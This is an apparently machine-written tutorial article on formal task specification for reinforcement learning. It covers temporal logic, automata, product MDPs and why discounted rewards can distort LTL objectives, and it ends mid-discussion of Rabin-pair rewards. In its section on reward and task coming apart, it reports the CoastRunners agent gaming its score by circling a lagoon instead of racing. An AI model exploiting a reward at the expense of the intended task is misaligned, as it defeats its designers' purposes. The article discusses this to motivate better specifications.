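# Temporal logic, reward machines and constraints as specifications for reinforcement learning

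## Specifying a task for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Designers normally specify the task through the reward alone. This approach is flexible, but the reward is hard to get right and hard for anyone else to inspect.

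Researchers have developed more explicit ways to state a task. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on how events unfold over time, such as "the robot never enters the stairwell". A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards based on it. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the ordinary reward and adds limits, such as a cap on the expected number of collisions. Each gives an outsider a definite standard for checking the agent's behaviour. Their practical value is harder to judge, because a real agent has seen only a finite amount of its environment, has to explore in order to learn, and usually relies on a neural network, all of which limits what anyone can prove about it. A formal specification may also merely move the difficulty of saying what one wants from the reward to the formula.

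### The standard model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of the agent's environment. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a start state $s_0$ and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while others use the whole history, and either kind may choose at random. A run is an infinite sequence of states. A fixed policy determines the probability of every event, such as "the run reaches state $s$".

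To turn this into a learning problem the designer adds a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discounted return of a run is

$$R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead is weighted at about 35%, and with $\gamma=0.99$ at about 90%. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. Discounting also favors earlier rewards, whether or not the designer wanted this. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

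If the agent knew $P$ and $R$, it could compute an optimal policy. Usually it does not, and Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to manage without them. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally ever after. An agent that has all the Q-values needs nothing else, since it can pick the action with the highest one. So the agent keeps a table with one guess for each pair of state and action. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, it corrects one entry:

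$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the old guess is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 4, and $\gamma=0.9$, then the bracket equals $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the new guess is 3.3, halfway between the old guess and the bracketed value.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true Q-values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof also assumes a look-up table. Watkins had already shown that the method may not converge correctly with other representations, which include neural networks.

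This theorem has two drawbacks for a designer who wants assurance. It holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound how good the policy is after any finite number of steps. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state, including actions the designer would rather it never took. Watkins and Dayan conceded that this condition is strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with a weaker condition under the same assumptions.

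### When the reward and the task come apart

A reward function serves the designer if the policies that earn the most reward are the ones the designer wanted. Many researchers assume that such a function always exists. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, quote this assumption as the "reward hypothesis" and credit it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Even if that is true, it doesn't help designers find the signal. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, call the search for it "reward engineering" and say researchers turned to temporal logic because this search is difficult.

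OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known failure in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The OpenAI team used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect success in the race closely enough. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

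The learning algorithm worked as intended. The agent found a policy that earned more reward than finishing the race, and a stronger algorithm might only have found the lagoon sooner. Watkins and Dayan's theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns the best policy for whatever reward the designer wrote down. DeepMind (2020) treats the case as one of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. On that account, the rewards for the targets changed which policy was optimal. This describes the mechanism correctly, but according to Clark and Amodei the points were part of the game's own scoring, not hints that a designer had added.

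Clark and Amodei suggested that an agent could imitate human players, that people could rate its attempts, or that designers could carry over a reward learned from many similar games, though they warned that a reward carried over this way might also be faulty. In all these proposals, designers write down less of the task and leave the agent to infer the rest, whereas formal specification has them write down more of it.

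### What an outsider can check

An inspector who used the score to judge whether the boat did its job would have been misled. She needed to know whether the boat crossed the finish line, and she needed an agreed way to determine that from the record of the run.

Formal specifications are built from propositions, which are statements about the current state that are either true or false, such as "the boat is past the finish line" or "the boat is on fire". A labelling function $L$ maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. When the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the resulting sequence of sets $L(s_0), L(s_1), L(s_2), \dots$ is called a trace. The trace leaves out everything else about the run, including the boat's speed and score. A formula of temporal logic is true or false of the trace, so no formula can correct for a proposition that the designer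 forgot or that the labelling function assigns incorrectly.

A specification is checkable if a third party can decide whether a run or a policy meets it without asking the designer what she meant. To check a run, the third party needs the trace. Checking a policy also requires the MDP, because the result is the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run under that policy satisfies the formula. Some specifications apply only to policies. For example, a single run with three collisions neither meets nor violates a limit of one collision per run on average.

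An ordinary reward can be checked only in a weaker sense. Anyone who has the reward function and a record of the run can add up the return, but they can't tell from a return of 940 whether the agent succeeded, because no passing score is defined. A higher return can also come from worse behavior, as it did in CoastRunners, where the agent scored higher by racing badly.

Checking is still difficult because runs in the model are infinite and logs are finite. One fall in the log proves that "the robot never falls" is false, but no log is long enough to prove it true. A log can prove that "the boat eventually finishes" is true, but Yang and colleagues note that one may have to inspect the entire infinite run to establish a violation of this kind of requirement. Strictly, then, no matter when the log ends, the boat in the lagoon has not yet violated the requirement. A deadline ("the boat finishes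 within ten minutes") solves this problem, but somebody has to choose the time limit.

### From program verification to learning agents

The logic came from computer science, where Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed it as a tool for proving programs correct. Classical work had treated correctness as a relation between input and output, which suits programs that compute a result and stop but not operating systems, which normally keep running. Pnueli described a program by its states and the possible transitions between them, so that an execution is a sequence of states. He concentrated on two kinds of property, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that something holds throughout an execution, for example that two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. Eventuality means that whenever one thing happens, another follows sooner or later,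 for example that the system grants every request. He took his operators for "always" and "eventually" from an existing logic of tenses and preferred them to explicit clock variables, which he thought too powerful for the purpose.

Pnueli's notion of a system was broad enough to include "robot driving programs", which he mentioned in passing. He also showed that an algorithm can decide eventuality properties when the system has finitely many states. To check whether $q$ always follows $p$, the algorithm deletes every state in which $q$ holds and searches the remaining states for an infinite execution that starts where $p$ holds. The property is true if there is no such execution that is also fair, meaning that no process waits forever while it could take a step. But the algorithm needs the complete transition graph, which a learning agent does not have at the start, and Pnueli's systems did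 not include probabilities.

In 2014 two papers applied temporal logic to MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, had the agent build a model from the transitions it observes and use it to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. They proved that, with high probability, the agent finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many steps. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derived a reward from the formula so that existing reinforcement-learning algorithms could be used, and tested the method on a grid world and a traffic network. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier paper by Henriques and colleagues (2012), which dealt with formulas whose truth can be decided within a known number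 of steps.

Around the same time, a broader group of AI researchers also called for verification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), published in AI Magazine in 2015, set out the research programme behind an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It distinguished verification, which proves that a system has certain formal properties, from validity, which concerns whether a system with those properties behaves acceptably. A verification theorem, they wrote, has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". A verified agent can still misbehave if $\varphi$ is false in the real world or $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps its dirt container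 and cleans up the same dirt again.

Russell and his co-authors wanted more formal specification, but they also raised serious doubts about it. They judged that the known statistical bounds required prohibitively large samples even for simple learning agents that observe everything. They added that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification itself because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

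### The courier example

We can illustrate these ideas with a toy problem small enough to work through by hand. A delivery robot starts at a depot, D, and takes parcels to a customer, W. The short route takes one step but passes a stairwell, X, which the robot falls into with probability $q=0.01$ and never gets out of. The long route goes through a corridor, C, and takes two steps, with no risk. From W the robot returns to D in one step.

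| State | Action | Next state | True propositions in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (depot, start) | short | W with probability 0.99, X with probability 0.01 | none |
| D (depot, start) | long | C | none |
| C (corridor) | continue | W | none |
| W (customer) | return | D | delivered |
| X (stairwell) | stay | X | fallen |

The robot has a real choice only at D, so a policy that depends only on the current state must be "short", "long" or a fixed random mixture of the two. The last column of the table gives the labelling function. Under "long" the trace is always ∅, ∅, {delivered}, ∅, ∅, {delivered} and so on, where ∅ is the empty set. Under "short" there are many possible traces. If the robot falls on its third trip, for example, the trace is ∅, {delivered}, ∅, {delivered}, ∅, followed by {fallen} for ever.

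Even in this small example, a single run of Q-learning cannot meet the condition of infinitely many trials. A robot that keeps trying the short route will with probability 1 end up in the stairwell, and from there it can never try anything at D again. Somebody has to carry the robot back to the depot, which Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows because it does not require each episode to begin where the last one ended.

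The designer wants deliveries to continue forever without a fall, but has so far stated this only in English, and the table contains no reward. Ordinarily, the designer would now choose a positive reward for W, a negative reward for X and a discount factor, and hope that together they make the long route optimal. Someone inspecting a trace would check whether "delivered" keeps recurring and whether "fallen" ever appears.

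## Writing a requirement in linear temporal logic

In LTL, the courier designer's requirement is

$$\mathsf{GF}\,w\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg x$$

where $w$ stands for "delivered" and $x$ for "fallen". It means that at every step another delivery still lies ahead, and that the robot never falls. The small letters are propositions, while the capitals W and X in the courier example are states. LTL also has an operator X, for "next", which has nothing to do with the stairwell.

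### Grammar and meaning

Five rules generate every formula:

$$\varphi ::= a \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\wedge\varphi \;\mid\; \mathsf{X}\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$$

Any proposition $a$ is a formula, and so is the result of negating a formula, joining two with "and", putting X in front of one, or putting U ("until") between two. The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Or" is defined using "not" and "and", "eventually $\varphi$" is $\mathsf{F}\varphi = \text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" is $\mathsf{G}\varphi = \neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$, because a formula always holds if its negation never does.

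A formula is true or false of a whole trace $\sigma$. Let $\sigma[0]$ be the first set of propositions in the trace, and $\sigma[i{:}]$ what is left of the trace after removing the first $i$ sets. Yang and colleagues give the standard definition, in which $\sigma\models\varphi$ means that $\sigma$ satisfies $\varphi$:

- $\sigma\models a$ if $a$ is in $\sigma[0]$.
- $\sigma\models\neg\varphi$ if $\sigma$ does not satisfy $\varphi$.
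- $\sigma\models\varphi\wedge\psi$ if $\sigma$ satisfies both.
- $\sigma\models\mathsf{X}\varphi$ if $\sigma[1{:}]\models\varphi$.
- $\sigma\models\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ if there is some $j\ge 0$ with $\sigma[j{:}]\models\psi$, and $\sigma[k{:}]\models\varphi$ for every $k<j$.

In the examples below, the last set before the dots repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning | Satisfied by | Violated by |
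|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | delivered at the first step | {w}, ∅, … | ∅, {w}, ∅, … |
| $\neg x$ | not fallen at the first step | ∅, {x}, … | {x}, … |
| $\mathsf{X}\,w$ | delivered at the second step | ∅, {w}, ∅, … | {w}, ∅, … |
| $\mathsf{F}\,w$ | delivered at some step | ∅, ∅, {w}, ∅, … | ∅, … |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\neg x$ | fallen at no step | ∅, {w}, ∅, … | ∅, ∅, {x}, … |
| $\neg x\,\mathsf{U}\,w$ | a delivery comes, and no fall precedes it | ∅, {w}, {x}, … | ∅, … |

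The second row shows that without the G, the formula permits a fall at any step after the first. The "until" in the last row is also easy to misread. It allows the robot to fall straight after its first delivery, but it requires that delivery to happen, so a robot that stands safely in the depot forever violates it. Some authors add a "weak until" that drops this requirement.

### One delivery, endless deliveries, permanent delivery

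F w, GF w and FG w are different requirements. F w is true as soon as the robot has delivered one parcel. GF w requires F w to hold at every step, so every delivery must be followed by another, and the robot has to deliver infinitely often. FG w is true if "delivered" holds at every step from some point on. No policy can satisfy FG w here, because the robot leaves the customer one step after arriving.

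FG suits tasks in which the agent must reach a condition and then keep it. Yang and colleagues write three standard control problems as temporal logic formulas, one of which uses FG. In Pendulum-Swing-Up, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there (FG up). In Mountain-Car, a car only has to reach its goal once (F goal), and in Cart-Pole, a pole that starts upright must never tip over (G up).

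In the courier MDP, GF w already implies G ¬x, the second half of the requirement, because a robot in the stairwell never gets out and so never delivers again. This would change if the building's staff started carrying fallen robots back to the depot. A robot that falls about once in a hundred trips would then satisfy GF w with probability 1, and only G ¬x would rule it out. Dropping a clause because the current model makes it unnecessary therefore makes the specification depend on that model.

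GF w also doesn't limit the time between deliveries. A robot that waits one day before its second delivery, two days before its third, four before its fourth, and so on, still satisfies it.

### Satisfaction probability

The score of a policy $\pi$ is its satisfaction probability:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\sigma\models\varphi)$$

Under "long", the courier's only possible trace satisfies GF w ∧ G ¬x, so the satisfaction probability is 1.

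Under "short", the robot survives each trip with probability 0.99, and it survives $n$ trips with probability $0.99^n$. That is about 37% for 100 trips and 0.7% for 500. Never falling requires surviving every trip, and $0.99^n$ approaches 0 as $n$ grows, so the probability that the robot never falls is 0.

| Formula | Always short | Always long |
|---|---|---|
| F w | 0.99 | 1 |
| GF w | 0 | 1 |
| FG w | 0 | 0 |
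| G ¬x | 0 | 1 |
| GF w ∧ G ¬x | 0 | 1 |

The score may be stricter than designers expect. A robot that picks the short route at random on one trip in a million falls on average once in a hundred million trips, but it will eventually fall, so it scores 0, the same as a robot that always takes the short route. Yet a robot that takes the short route on its first trip and the long route on every later trip scores 0.99. If a designer cares only about the robot's working life, a bounded requirement such as "no fall in the first 10,000 steps" better describes what she wants.

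Satisfaction probability also ignores how often a policy makes progress. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that makes progress at every step but has a 50% chance of failing altogether. The first has the higher satisfaction probability, however high the second's average rate of progress.

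### Classes of formulas

Formulas differ in how much of a trace is needed to determine whether the trace satisfies them. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted formulas into seven classes in 1987, and Yang and colleagues restate these classes in terms of prefixes, the finite beginnings of a trace.

A formula is *finitary* if, for some fixed number $H$, the first $H$ sets of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. An example is "delivered within two steps of the start", $w\vee\mathsf{X}w\vee\mathsf{XX}w$, with $H=3$. Finitary formulas can get long in plain LTL. For example, saying that $a$ holds for 100 steps requires a conjunction of 100 terms.

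A formula is a *guarantee* formula if there is a set $L$ of finite traces such that a trace satisfies the formula exactly when at least one of its prefixes is in $L$. For F w, the set $L$ contains all finite traces in which a delivery occurs.

A formula is a *safety* formula if there is a set $L$ of finite traces such that a trace satisfies the formula exactly when all its prefixes are in $L$. For G ¬x, $L$ is the set of finite traces without a fall. A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a safety formula and a guarantee formula.

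The other four classes are larger. Obligation formulas combine safety and guarantee formulas with "and", "or" and "not", as in F w ∧ G ¬x. A recurrence formula requires infinitely many prefixes to be in $L$, as with GF w. A persistence formula requires all but finitely many prefixes to be in $L$, as with FG w. Reactivity formulas combine recurrence and persistence formulas, and every LTL formula belongs to this class.

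The full courier requirement is a recurrence formula. Let $L$ be the set of finite traces that end in a delivery and include no fall. If infinitely many prefixes of a trace are in $L$, then deliveries recur and no fall occurs, since every prefix after a fall would include it. A finite log can therefore refute the requirement only if it contains a fall, and can never confirm it. The class of a formula also determines whether a learning agent can have a PAC guarantee of near-optimal performance after a bounded number of samples.

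### Other logics a designer can choose

Some tasks, such as a game or a robot's eight-hour shift, come to an end. LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, is used for these tasks. It has the same grammar as LTL but evaluates formulas on a trace with a last step. "Always" then means "until the end of the trace", and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next one. A "weak next" operator is true there. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work on specifying rewards through logic now uses LTLf.

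Formulas written for infinite traces can change meaning on finite ones. On a finite trace, GF w requires a delivery at or after every step, including the last, so it holds exactly when the robot delivers at the last step. FG w requires "delivered" to hold from some step to the end, and the last step alone is enough. Both formulas therefore mean "the trace ends with a delivery". To require repeated deliveries, the courier's designer would have to specify a number, such as twenty before the end of the shift.

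For physical systems, engineers often use signal temporal logic. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and its operators have time limits. If $d$ is the distance to the stairwell in metres, then $\mathsf{G}_{[0,60]}(d>0.5)$ means that the robot stays more than half a metre away for the next 60 seconds. The logic also gives each run a robustness score. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it doesn't. The score of $d>0.5$ at one moment is the margin $d-0.5$. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the scores they combine, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. If the robot's distance falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and then to 0.7 metres, the margins are 1.5, 0.7 and 0.2, so the score is 0.2. If its closest distance were 0.4 metres instead, the score would be −0.1.

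This value gives a learner more information than true or false because it distinguishes a near miss from a severe failure. But the minimum depends only on the worst moment. And when a conjunction combines a distance in metres with a temperature in degrees, the choice of units determines which one sets the minimum.

Plain LTL leaves the labelling function outside the formula. Somebody has to write the code that decides when "at the parcel" is true. Olivieri and colleagues object that most work treats this code as a black box, which makes errors likely and the formula less transparent than it looks. Their answer is a first-order extension of LTLf, in which a formula of, for example, real arithmetic can stand wherever LTLf has a proposition. A warehouse robot's condition for picking up the right box becomes

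$$(x-x_o)^2+(y-y_o)^2<r^2\;\wedge\; i=\text{“H123”}\;\wedge\;\mathit{weight}<10$$

where $(x,y)$ is the position of the robot, $(x_o,y_o)$ that of the box, and $i$ the identifier of the box. At each step, a standard solver for such formulas works out whether the condition holds. The method then swaps each first-order part for an ordinary proposition, which leaves an LTLf formula.

In its general form, this logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the operators that refer to the next value of a variable, so that decidability depends only on the chosen theory and its quantifiers. This restriction seems minor, though a designer who wants to limit how far the robot moves in one step would have to include its speed in the state. The extension makes the labelling function visible, so an inspector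 can question the radius $r$ or the weight limit, but it can't help if the inventory database lists the wrong weight.

### From formula to automaton

A formula is a statement about an infinite trace, but an agent acts one step at a time and needs to track its progress toward satisfying the formula. The usual solution is to compile the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one set of true propositions at a time.

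Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, build such automata by asking, after each step, what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. We can do this by hand for GF w ∧ G ¬x:

1. If the set contains $x$, then G ¬x has failed. What remains is "false", and it stays false whatever comes later.
2. If the set contains $w$ but not $x$, the robot has made the delivery that was due. GF w still requires further deliveries and G ¬x still forbids falls, so what remains is the original formula.
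3. If the set contains neither, what remains is F w ∧ GF w ∧ G ¬x. But GF w already implies F w, so this is equivalent to the original formula.

There are only two different remainders, and they become the automaton's two states, "ok" and "trap". These states aren't enough on their own, because a robot that stands idle forever also stays in "ok". So we mark the transitions that read a delivery as accepting and require the run to take accepting transitions infinitely often.

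| State | Set read | Next state | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ok | contains w but not x | ok | yes |
| ok | contains neither | ok | no |
| ok | contains x | trap | no |
| trap | any | trap | no |

Hahn and colleagues use the same automaton, with other letters, in one of their examples.

### The product MDP

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. When the agent takes an action, $s$ changes according to the environment's transition probabilities and $q$ changes according to the label. In Hahn and colleagues' version, the automaton reads the label of the state the agent is leaving.

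The courier has four states and the automaton two, which makes eight pairs. Starting from (D, ok), the robot can reach five of them.

| Product state | Action | Next product state | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (D, ok) | short | (W, ok) with probability 0.99, (X, ok) with probability 0.01 | no |
| (D, ok) | long | (C, ok) | no |
| (C, ok) | continue | (W, ok) | no |
| (W, ok) | return | (D, ok) | yes |
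| (X, ok) | stay | (X, trap) | no |
| (X, trap) | stay | (X, trap) | no |

The fall registers one step late, on the transition from the stairwell to itself. The other three pairs, in which the robot is elsewhere after a fall, would matter only if the robot could get out of the stairwell.

To find the best satisfaction probability, we look for end components. An end component is a set of states and some of their actions, such that an agent using only those actions can stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. (D, ok), (C, ok) and (W, ok) form one with the actions "long", "continue" and "return". The action "short" can't belong to it, because it may lead out. This end component contains the accepting transition, so a courier that stays in it and keeps using all of the component's actions satisfies the formula with probability 1. (X, trap) is also an end component, but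 it has no accepting transition. For a Büchi condition like this one, the best satisfaction probability in any product is the highest probability of reaching an end component with an accepting transition. The courier starts inside one, so its best satisfaction probability is 1.

End components depend on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. "Short" would still score 0 if the risk on the short route were one in a billion, and would score 1 if that risk were zero.

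Yang and colleagues point out that the best policy for an LTL formula may depend on the history. For example, a robot that must visit room A and later room B should turn different ways in the same corridor depending on whether it has been to A. In the product, the automaton state records this, so the policy only needs the current pair. A learning agent doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities, but it has the automaton and can update $q$ itself. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, says that most methods take this approach before they attach a reward to the product.

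### Acceptance conditions and the trouble with guessing

The courier's automaton is deterministic because each combination of a state and a set of propositions leads to exactly one next state. It also has a Büchi condition, under which a run is accepting if it takes at least one of the accepting transitions infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express some LTL formulas, such as FG w.

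No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy FG w. Suppose one did. If it reads {w} forever, the trace satisfies the formula, so the run eventually takes an accepting transition. If we insert one ∅ after that transition and then return to {w} forever, the trace still satisfies the formula, so another accepting transition must follow. Repeating this insertion forever gives a trace with infinitely many accepting transitions, which the automaton accepts. But the trace also has infinitely many steps without a delivery, so it violates FG w.

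One remedy is a stronger condition called a Rabin condition, which consists of pairs $(B_i,G_i)$ of sets of transitions. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions in $B_i$ only finitely often and some transition in $G_i$ infinitely often. With this condition, a single state suffices for FG $w$, with one pair in which $B$ contains the transitions that read no $w$ and $G$ contains those that read $w$. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula, though some formulas need many pairs.

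The other remedy keeps the Büchi condition and gives up determinism. In a nondeterministic automaton, a state may have several transitions for the same set, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one of the resulting runs is accepting. This works for a completed trace, because we can look at all of it before choosing the run. In a product MDP, the agent has to choose each automaton transition before it knows how the next random event turns out.

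For example, an environment might toss a fair coin at every step, while each transition in the automaton also specifies the next result, heads or tails. If the specified result is wrong, the run fails. Every sequence of tosses has one run in which all the specified results are correct, so the automaton accepts every sequence and the true satisfaction probability is 1. But an agent in the product would have to predict every toss. It predicts $n$ tosses correctly with probability $0.5^n$, so the product yields a satisfaction probability of 0. Hahn and colleagues note that the product can only underestimate the true probability, because an accepting run in the product always comes from a trace that satisfies the formula.

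Limit-deterministic Büchi automata fix this by restricting where the choices can occur. Such an automaton has an initial part and a deterministic final part. The final part contains all the accepting transitions, and a run that enters it never leaves. According to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced these automata, building on work by Vardi, to decide whether a system satisfies a formula with probability 1.

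For FG w, the initial part is one waiting state that allows any set, and the final part is one state that allows only sets containing $w$. The agent decides when to jump from the first to the second. If it jumps too early, the run fails at the next step without $w$, but jumping late does no harm. An agent controlling a pendulum can therefore swing it up, steady it, and jump only once it can keep it upright.

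The general definition still allows guesses about coin tosses in the initial part, so researchers use translations that avoid this problem. In the automata of *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), both parts are deterministic and the jump is the only choice. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "suitable" if the best policy in the product is also the best in the original MDP, and they rely on an earlier proof that every LTL formula has a suitable automaton.

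### How large the automata become

Esparza and colleagues give translations whose worst-case size matches the theoretical optimum. For a formula of length $n$, a nondeterministic Büchi automaton may need exponentially many states, and a deterministic Rabin automaton or a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton may need doubly exponentially many, on the order of $2^{2^n}$. A formula can produce at most $2^{2^n}$ remainders, where $n$ is now the number of subformulas that are not conjunctions or disjunctions. The courier's requirement has five of these (GF w, F w, w, G ¬x and ¬x), so the bound is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, but its automaton has two states.

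*Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) gives the standard worst-case complexity results for checking a formula. With a fixed policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain and checking is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough. Checking over all policies of an MDP is 2EXPTIME-complete, and the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula.

Formulas that people write in practice tend to produce automata much smaller than the worst case. Across the 21 models on which Hahn and colleagues tested their method, all but two of the automata had at most five states. The largest had 25, for a task in which the agent collects three types of coupon and may incur at most one of two types of penalty. That is about the size one would expect, since each of the eight combinations of coupons can occur with any of three permitted penalty records, and there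 is also a trap state. Each further thing to track multiplies the number of states, and taking the product with the environment multiplies it again by the number of environment states, here 36.

Translation software has also improved. For a long time, tools obtained Rabin automata by building a nondeterministic automaton and then making it deterministic, which *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes as hardly scalable. Newer translators go directly from the formula to a Rabin automaton or produce an automaton that is only limit-deterministic. The model checker PRISM has ready-made automata for a handful of common properties and can call external translators for the rest.

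## Turning the formula into rewards

The state of the product MDP records the agent's progress, but Q-learning also needs a reward at every step. One option is to give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for every other transition, so that an agent that satisfies the formula keeps collecting rewards forever, while one that violates it eventually stops. Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) used a reward of this kind, which later proved unsound, as Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues recount in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024). The courier example shows why.

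### What discounting does to the courier

The courier's only accepting transition leads from (W, ok) back to (D, ok). On the short route this is the second step of a trip, and the robot gets that far with probability $1-q$. On the long route it is the third step, and the robot always gets there. The returns from the depot therefore satisfy

$$V_{\text{short}}=(1-q)(\gamma+\gamma^2V_{\text{short}}),\qquad V_{\text{long}}=\gamma^2+\gamma^3V_{\text{long}}$$

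Solving both equations and dropping a common factor of $\gamma$, which doesn't affect the comparison, leaves

$$\frac{1-q}{1-(1-q)\gamma^2}\quad\text{for short and}\quad\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^3}\quad\text{for long.}$$

If we cross-multiply, the terms in $\gamma^3$ cancel, and the short route has the higher return exactly when $\gamma<1-q$. With $q=0.01$, the threshold is 0.99. The table gives the returns with the common factor restored.

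| Discount factor | Always short | Always long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.50 | 2.99 |
| 0.99 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 0.999 | 82.6 | 333.0 |

The threshold arises because the extra step on the long route multiplies the value of everything that follows by $\gamma$, while the risk on the short route multiplies it by $1-q$. The robot takes the route with the smaller loss. But the discount factor doesn't change the satisfaction probabilities, which are 0 for "short" and 1 for "long".

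So the translation has changed the task. A designer who knew $q$ could choose a safe discount factor, but $q$ is one of the transition probabilities that the agent was supposed to learn without knowing. A safer stairwell makes the problem worse. If the robot fell once in a million trips, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.999999. Adding a penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the required penalty also depends on $q$.

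### Why a cleverer reward does not help

No reward works for every $q$, even for a formula as simple as F b, "reach the goal". Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved this in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Their Theorem 1 gives a set of states, actions and labels for which every choice of reward and discount factor fails under some transition probabilities, meaning that some policy maximises the return but not the probability of reaching the goal.

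In their example, the agent makes a single choice at the start. A direct action leads to the goal with probability $p_1$ and otherwise to a dead end. A slow action leads to a waiting state, where the agent stays at each step with probability $p_3$ and otherwise moves on to the goal. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose $p_1=p_3=1$. The direct action always reaches the goal, and the slow action never does, because the agent waits forever. A correct reward must therefore give the direct action a higher return, by some margin $\varepsilon$.
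2. Because of discounting, there is a step $t$ after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most $\varepsilon/2$.
3. Now lower $p_3$ very slightly, so that the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step $t$, and lower $p_1$ very slightly too. The slow action now reaches the goal with probability 1, since nobody waits forever, while the direct action sometimes fails.
4. The formula now favours the slow action. But the returns have hardly moved, so the direct action still has the higher one.

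The proof lets the reward depend on any amount of the past, so giving the reward a memory doesn't help. Alur and colleagues add that a small change to the proof covers safety formulas such as G b. However, the result depends on the designer fixing the reward before the bad probabilities are chosen. If the MDP's probabilities are known, a suitable reward may well exist, as it does for the courier. The theorem also assumes that the designer leaves the MDP unchanged and discounts the rewards. Each scheme below relaxes at least one of these conditions.

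### Rewards from Rabin pairs

The 2014 scheme of Sadigh and colleagues did not fix the discount factor. As Hahn and colleagues describe it, the scheme translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and turns each pair $(B_i,G_i)$ into a separate reward function. A transition in $G_i$ earns a positive reward $R_+$, a transition in $B_i$ earns a penalty of $R_-$, and all other transitions earn 0. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy with the highest return also satisfies it with probability 1, provided the discount factor and the ratio $R_-/R_+$ are high enough. Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim with two small grid worlds.

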